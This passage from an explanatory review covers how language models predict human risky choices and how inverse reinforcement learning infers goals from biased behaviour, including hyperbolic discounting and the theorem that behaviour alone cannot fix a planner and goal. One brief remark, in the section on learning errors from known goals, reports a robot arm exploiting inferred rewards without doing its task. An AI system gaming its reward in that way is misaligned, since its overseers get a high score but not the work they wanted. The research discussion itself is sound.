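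A model can match human answers without arriving at them as people do. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) makes this point about language models with the St Petersburg game. In one version, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is €2 if heads comes on the first toss, €4 on the second, €8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds €1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. A language model might also bid a small amount, but only because it has learned that reasonable answers to such questions are usually small.

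To find out, an experimenter could change when the game ends. If it ends without a prize after ten tails, its expected value is €10. If it ends after 20, the value is €20, but the extra prizes are so unlikely that many people might ignore them. A model whose bid doubles between the two versions is probably calculating expected value, even if its bid in the original game looked human. An equivalent test for Centaur would change something that a theory of human thinking treats as important, then check whether the model and new participants change their choices in the same way. The tests with new stories and tasks begin to do this.

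Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a tool for developing theories. Like the lookup table that Fudenberg and colleagues used for lotteries, it estimates how much of people's behaviour is predictable. Researchers can then look for cases that a simpler theory predicts less well, as Peterson and colleagues did to build their mixture.

### What language models expect of people

Centaur needed training on human choices because ordinary language models seem to predict them inaccurately. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 predict the choices in choices13k. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions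 were closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's.

The bias depended on step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4o answered immediately, its correlation with the rule was only 0.28, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities entirely. In the step-by-step version, the models also gave all-or-nothing predictions. If 70% of people choose a gamble, a prediction of 100% is wrong by 30 points even though the majority did choose it. But the models predicted nearly as much rationality when Liu and colleagues asked for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, so the all-or-nothing format doesn't explain the bias.

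Liu and colleagues suggest that models might learn to assume people are rational from books and articles whose editors have removed many of the writers' mistakes. People also tend to treat a choice as rational when they infer what someone wants from it, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. A model can therefore predict behaviour badly even when its assumptions about people seem right to those who check them.

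Some later models have the same bias. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports an experiment with a game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025, overestimated how strategically people would play. The researchers told PsyPost, for *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, that they chose the game because decades of human results were available for comparison.

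Most of the evidence on models from late 2025 and 2026 concerns their own choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tests models on choices between gambles and sure amounts. GPT-5.2 gambled 99% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 3% when it had the lower one. The figures were 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 83% and 54% for the older GPT-4o mini. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also finds that models that reason before answering make more rational choices. But a model that always picks the option with the higher expected value might still know that people don't always do so.

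Newer language models do not become more rational in every respect. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, but their answers to questions about preferences became more like people's. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models in one gambling task treated likely events as even more likely and unlikely ones as even less likely, the opposite of the pattern prospect theory describes in people.

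This makes it risky to use language models as substitutes for people. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes a solver, which finds the right answer to a strategic problem, from a sampler, which reproduces the range of things people might do. In a negotiation, people concede too late, misjudge their bargaining power and sometimes fail to agree. The study's models could produce varied and plausible conversations that all ended in the same way, so a researcher who checked only for variety would have approved them. The finding that models overestimate people's rationality therefore extends to several models from 2025, but we don't yet know whether it holds for the newest ones. Repeating the predictions of Liu and colleagues with current models would test this directly.

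### When extra structure pays

Structured models usually still contain noise. The agents in Jacob and colleagues' mazes and Zhu and colleagues' forgetful agents both made a softmax choice after searching. Modellers therefore have to decide how much of the behaviour to explain by structure and how much to attribute to noise.

Extra parameters improve predictions only if they remove more error than estimating them adds. When n is large, estimating one more parameter from n independent choices worsens the average log score on new choices by about 1/(2n). Suppose a second curve of decision weights has two parameters and would improve the score by 0.01 if their values were known. Adding the curve improves predictions only when it is estimated from more than about 100 choices. A flexible network that behaves as if it had 1,000 parameters and could improve the score by 0.05 needs more than about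 10,000. In choices13k, simple theories likewise predicted better on small samples and flexible ones on large samples.

The calculation assumes that the new choices come from the same people and the same kind of problem. If they don't, the quality of a model's predictions depends on whether its parameters describe something that stays the same. The walker's five-step budget still applies in the next maze, but an error rate fitted to the first two mazes doesn't. A structured model can also carry over patterns that don't hold in the new setting, as the networks trained on online participants did when used to predict laboratory choices.

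With a few dozen choices among distinct options that are all easy to find, softmax with a sensible default is hard to beat. A structured model is worth using when options duplicate one another, when good ones are hard to find, or when the agent keeps making the same mistake. It can also be worth using when it predicts no better, if someone plans to change the agent's circumstances. The budget model barely improved predictions of chess moves, but a coach deciding whether to give a player more time could still use its estimates.

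## Inferring goals from flawed behaviour

A coach who estimates how far a chess player looks ahead can assume that the player wants to win, but in other settings the goal is often as uncertain as the errors. Computer scientists use the term inverse reinforcement learning for inferring goals from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a computer searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. Steinhardt and Evans define the inverse problem as finding the reward function from the agent's behaviour, given the possible situations, the available actions and their effects. An observer could copy the agent without inferring its reward function, but the copy would repeat the agent's mistakes and may not show what to do in new situations.

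By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent has the reward function R is

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(R) is how plausible R was beforehand. To work out P(actions | R), the observer has to assume a planner, the procedure that turns goals into behaviour, errors included. Most methods assume that the agent always chooses the best action or makes a softmax choice. Random errors average out, but an observer who makes either assumption will explain a pattern in the errors by giving the agent goals it doesn't have.

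### The walk past the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, which also fitted GPT-4o's choices between sums of money. In the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward R that is d steps away is worth R/(1 + d) now. Suppose the doughnut is worth 10 and the café meal 18, and the café is one step further away than the doughnut shop.

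| Where the person is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 10/1 = 10 | 18/2 = 9 |
| Three steps earlier | 10/4 = 2.5 | 18/5 = 3.6 |

The person prefers the café from a distance and the doughnut at the door, although neither has changed. This can't happen under exponential discounting, in which each step of delay removes the same percentage of a reward's value. If each step removes 10%, the café is worth 1.62 times as much as the doughnut from any distance. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), exponential discounting is the only form that never produces such reversals.

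The person's route depends on both their discount curve and whether they foresee the reversal. A naive agent expects to go on preferring the café, so it takes the shortest route and ends up with a doughnut. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. If there is no other route, it may go straight to a nearer doughnut shop.

An observer who knows how the person discounts can infer from their choices roughly how much they value the café meal. Suppose the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal is worth an unknown amount, R. The person set out for the café, so R/5 was more than 2.5 and R is above 12.5. The person gave in at the door, so R/2 was less than 10 and R is below 20. For a naive agent, the walk therefore implies that the café meal is better than the doughnut, but less than twice as good.

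An observer who doesn't allow for discounting can easily reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose the observer starts with even odds and assumes that people end up at the place they prefer 80% of the time. Each doughnut then quadruples the odds that the person prefers doughnuts, so more observations make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. After five in a row, the odds are about 1,000 to one.

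Evans and colleagues tested this with three walks by the same simulated agent, which went to a doughnut shop twice and took the longer route to the café once. Their model, which allowed for both kinds of discounting and random noise, gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

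When 50 people saw the same walks, 54% said the agent preferred the café. The researchers count this as agreement with their model, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so people may have been evenly divided. The result is better evidence that people don't simply assume someone prefers whatever they choose most often.

People's explanations also depended on what they knew about the agent. One group of 120 had seen the agent go efficiently to the café on two earlier occasions, and gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people saw a single walk with no history and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned a plain preference or a false belief, such as not knowing about a nearer doughnut shop, more often than temptation. These explanations also ranked above temptation in the model, because temptation explains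 the walk only if the café's value lies in a narrow range.

### One behaviour and many goals

Evans and colleagues chose a short list of possible planners in advance. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) asks what an observer could infer without such a list. It assumes the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy p(R). A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

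For any goal, some planner produces the behaviour π, because a planner can ignore the goal. For example, the naive walker's behaviour fits all of the following pairs of planner and goal.

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee the reversal | Café 18, doughnut 10 |
| Does what a naive hyperbolic planner would do with the opposite goal | Café −18, doughnut −10 |
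| Behaves like the walker whatever the goal | Everything is worth 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the walker takes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the walker takes, 0 for any other |

These pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't separate them, but they differ in what would help the walker. An assistant that believed the walker was a naive discounter would suggest a route that avoids the doughnut shop. One that believed the negative values were correct would keep the walker away from both places. If everything is worth 0, nothing the assistant does matters, and if the walker earns 1 for each action taken, the walker is already doing everything right.

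Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less serious than not knowing the planner, which leaves every goal possible even with a complete record of behaviour. Doubling every reward does no harm because it leaves the best policy unchanged, as rescaling does for any utility function. Observers can resolve some other ambiguities about an optimal agent by watching it in more environments.

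Mindermann and Armstrong measure the danger by regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would. For any policy the observer follows on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest possible. Every reward function fits the behaviour, so the observer can't rule that one out.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that this doesn't work for inferring goals from flawed behaviour. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

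1. Any pair that fits contains the policy, because running the planner on the goal produces it. A program for the pair therefore needs only a few extra instructions to output the policy.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into a pair with a trivial goal ("ignore the goal and follow this policy") or into a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.
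4. Reversing both the planner and the goal also takes only a few instructions. If −p is the planner that does with any goal what p would do with its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R), so (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does and is about as simple.

If the shortest program for a reasonable account of the walker has a million characters and the extra instructions take 200, a program for the trivial goal needs at most 1,000,200 characters and may need far fewer. Giving planners and goals different weights doesn't help either. An observer who penalizes complicated goals more heavily will choose the trivial goal, because no goal is simpler, and one who penalizes complicated planners more heavily will choose the greedy planner.

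The proof depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the reasonable account has a one-character name. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that the few extra instructions be short. They also conjecture that the reasonable account is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main argument is that the reasonable account has to specify the size of every bias in every situation, including why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the account would have to settle questions that the policy leaves open. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed goal remains just as much of a problem.

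### What could narrow the choice

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, makes a related argument without a theorem. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. Even then, he argues, finding a reasonable description of what the person wants is an unsolved problem. An observer who only wants to imitate the person can compare models by how accurately they predict, but one who wants to do better than the person must also decide which behaviour to discard as a mistake, and predictive accuracy can't settle that. For example, the observer could predict perfectly that the walker will stop for a doughnut and still not know whether a friend should prevent it.

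Christiano accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving. He doubts that they will work for designing a city, and expects a full description of human mistakes to be as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour. Partial success at modelling mistakes could weaken these judgments about difficulty, but more data could not overturn the theorem, which holds even when behaviour is fully known.

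The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people constantly infer each other's goals and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which goals are likely. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. An observer who treats regret as a sign of error will conclude that the person's goal is to quit. But the regret is also behaviour, and the observer is assuming that it is evidence against the smoking.

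Knowledge of how an agent works can also narrow down its possible goals. Suppose a person will lose €100 unless they correctly name the thousandth digit of pi, and they get it wrong. An observer who assumes optimal choice must conclude that the person wanted to lose the money. An observer who knows roughly how much arithmetic people can do will give this mistake little weight and rely on easier choices, such as whether the person would hand over €100. Estimates of an agent's inference budget serve the same purpose. Evidence about the brain might also reveal desires that a person never acts on, though the observer would still have to decide whether such a desire was a real goal.

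If the walker visibly compares the café with the doughnut shop before choosing, that is evidence against a planner that ignores the goal. It doesn't show whether the goal is R or −R, because a process that seeks high values of R also seeks low values of −R. The observer still has to assume, without support from the data, that the process pursues its goal rather than avoiding it. Nearly everyone would accept this modest assumption.

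Selection is a less certain guide. If many biases were the best use of limited computation in ancestral environments, resource-rational analysis could indicate which planners people are likely to have. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false. Selection also acts through behaviour, so it can't favour one of two planner-goal pairs that always produce the same behaviour, and selection theorems have a similar limit. Selection arguments are more useful once other evidence has fixed the goal. For example, a biologist who assumes that a foraging animal wants food can predict its mistakes from the history of its environment.

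### When the error model is wrong

Observers usually have to rely on a model of an agent's errors that is at best roughly right. Steinhardt and Evans give several examples of the wrong conclusions this can lead to. A person walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes they knew it was closed concludes that they wanted a walk. Another person keeps forgetting passwords, and an observer who doesn't account for forgetting concludes that they like resetting them. It can also be hard to decide what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it isn't clear that the blow is evidence of the pilot's values.

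In their most detailed example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Without random noise, an ideal agent would start at once or never. Hyperbolic discounting can explain the delay. Suppose the work has a utility of −1 on the day Alice does it and brings a reward of 2.1 the day after.

- Working today is worth −1 + 2.1/2 = 0.05.
- Working tomorrow seems, from today, to be worth −1/2 + 2.1/3 = 0.20.

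Alice therefore puts the task off and makes the same calculation the next day. On the ninth day she can no longer postpone it, and 0.05 is better than nothing, so she does the work.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer who assumed that Alice was optimal apart from softmax noise. After Alice had put off the task for six days, this observer was very confident that finishing it was worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work on the last day, the observer attributed all her behaviour to a high level of noise, and the estimate of the reward returned to about its starting value. An observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care about finishing the task.

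A theory that assigns someone the wrong goal can also predict their behaviour well. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on the hundredth. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. The true theory could predict all of them, but it would score lower if small mistakes about the person's plans made it wrong on two days. Closer observation might help, since a student preparing for an examination reads differently from someone reading for pleasure. But an observer who judges theories only by overall accuracy may still choose the wrong one.

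Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that assuming the wrong planner almost always produces the wrong reward function, according to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). For example, an observer who assumes softmax choice will eventually identify the best policies only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. An absent-minded person who chooses correctly 60% of the time meets this condition, but the walker who usually stops for a doughnut on the way to a better meal does not.

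A mistake about the level of noise does less harm in a simple choice between two places. Suppose a person picks the café over the doughnut shop 73% of the time, so the log odds are about 1. In the softmax formula, the log odds equal β times the difference in value, so the café is better by 1 if β is 1 and by 0.5 if β is 2. The observer ranks the two places correctly either way. But if reaching the café requires a walk that lowers the value of going there by 0.7, the trip is worthwhile if β is 1 but not if β is 2.

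Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a more worrying result from Hong and colleagues (2023). When actions can vary continuously, as in steering a car, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed planner can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every small error is disastrous.

In a 2021 paper, *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan argued that errors can also help an observer who understands them. In the doughnut shop example, if an ideal agent who doesn't discount the future walks past the shop to the café, the observer learns only that the café is worth more than 10. If a naive hyperbolic discounter sets out for the café but stops for a doughnut, the observer learns that the café is worth between 12.5 and 20. The mistake reveals more about the strength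 of the preference than the successful trip does, if the observer knows how the person discounts.

### Writing the errors into the model

Some researchers model an agent's likely mistakes in detail before inferring its goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a planning agent that can go wrong in three ways: it may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or carry out a step it did not intend.

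In one experiment, 18 people watched an agent look for one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, where each key works only once. The agent once used a key on the first door on the way to the red gem, without collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck at the second. Both the people and the model inferred that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. A softmax model, which assumes that the agent plans perfectly apart from slips in single actions, shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, the only one that the agent could still reach without a key.

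In another experiment, 27 people watched an agent spell words with lettered blocks. When it stacked "paer", both the people and the full model inferred "pear". The softmax model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The full model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 and 0.86 in the two experiments, more strongly than those of the softmax model or any version that left out one kind of mistake. Simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake, and the softmax model did well when the agent had to retrace only a step or two. People could infer goals without being able to say what had gone wrong. In the spelling task, they correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time.

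These experiments measured agreement with people, and the observers knew that the goal was one of three gems or five words. It would be much harder to list every goal a person might have in ordinary life, or every way they might go wrong.

To learn more about the errors, Zhu and colleagues told the observer what their forgetful agents wanted, so the observer had to infer only how quickly the agents forgot. Even so, one agent's early actions fit a 40% chance of forgetting at each step about as well as a 60% chance.

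The researchers then trained a simulated assistant to use these estimates. It rarely interrupted agents with good memories, often reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go. The assistant knew the goal from the start, so this is evidence that behaviour can reveal a memory limit, but not that it can reveal both a memory limit and an unknown goal.

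### Learning the errors from known goals

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead of writing it by hand. As Shah explained in an interview with Daniel Filan, they used a neural network as the planner and fitted it together with the rewards to simulated behaviour in small grid worlds. Without further assumptions, the network and the rewards jointly reproduced the behaviour, but a computer that pursued the fitted rewards earned about zero on average, about the same as if it had pursued random goals. This is a practical example of the ambiguity in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem.

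Shah and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they revealed the true rewards in half the tasks, learned the planner from those, and then used it to infer the rewards in the rest. In the second, they first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted it to fit the agent's behaviour. The network would then tend to stay close to optimal planning instead of reversing both the planner and the goal.

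Both remedies assume that the agent uses the same planner in every task. Shah admits that he can't define this precisely, because a single planner could contain a separate rule for each task. He relies on neural networks tending to learn simple functions, and compares this to the assumption behind all learning from experience, that the future will resemble the past. The comparison is fair, but the theorem implies that simplicity would not be enough without the known rewards or the optimal starting point.

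Rewards are easy to know in a simulation but hard to know for real people, so Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. For someone who maximizes expected utility, two tickets are twice as good as one because they double the chance of the prize. But the people whose errors the observer wants to learn may not value a chance in proportion to its probability. Under the decision weights estimated from the Zurich students, a 2% chance of a prize is only about 1.4 times as valuable as a 1% chance.

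Schwarzer and colleagues also start from tasks with known rewards, but they train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without fitting a planner. They prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows. The main condition is that people behave the same way in training and in use.

In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. The researchers trained a second arm on the rewards they inferred from these gestures. It scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 means no progress from the starting distance and 1 means reaching the goal. An arm trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less. On the grid worlds from the 2019 study, the researchers' method did at least as well as the one that learned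 a planner from known rewards.

The method also did much better with predictable errors than with noisy ones. An arm that always reaches for the mirror image of its target misses, but an observer who has learned this rule can tell exactly where the target is. This supports the argument of Chan, Critch and Dragan that a known bias need not prevent an observer from inferring a goal.

The method's performance depends heavily on the amount of data. The main experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. In a version of the picking task with especially poor demonstrations, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 with only 80 tasks and 100 labels per task. The inferred rewards were also sometimes wrong in situations the labels didn't cover, and an arm trained on them could earn high rewards there without doing the task. All the demonstrators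 were programs, so the tests don't show whether people's errors are stable enough for the method to work.

### Limiting the errors without describing them

An observer may know that several people are reasonably good at a task without knowing how each of them goes wrong. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use this weaker knowledge in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The observer sets an upper limit on the share of achievable reward that each demonstrator might be losing. The method then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can rule out more reward functions but cannot restore any.

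Kim and colleagues prove that this can identify the right rewards even if no demonstrator comes close to the best behaviour, provided that the demonstrators' strengths together cover enough of the task. They tested it in a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the optimum under the inferred rewards. This shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. For a softmax method it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and 19 of the 20 walked past any given shortcut.

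The researchers also trained a small language model on five demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The rewards it learned ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the softmax method. The softmax method did worse than a reward function that treated all answers alike, which would have scored 50%.

The trivial goal reappears here, because every demonstrator is optimal if all actions earn the same reward. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the reward function that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline behaviour that the observer assumes is much worse. The choice of baseline and the limits on how much each demonstrator loses are both normative assumptions. When the limits are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually.

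Too strict a limit can exclude the true goal. The walker who eats a doughnut worth 10 instead of a café meal worth 18 loses 44% of the available reward. An observer who assumed a loss of at most 10% would conclude that the café is worth no more than about 11, and would see little reason to help the walker reach it.
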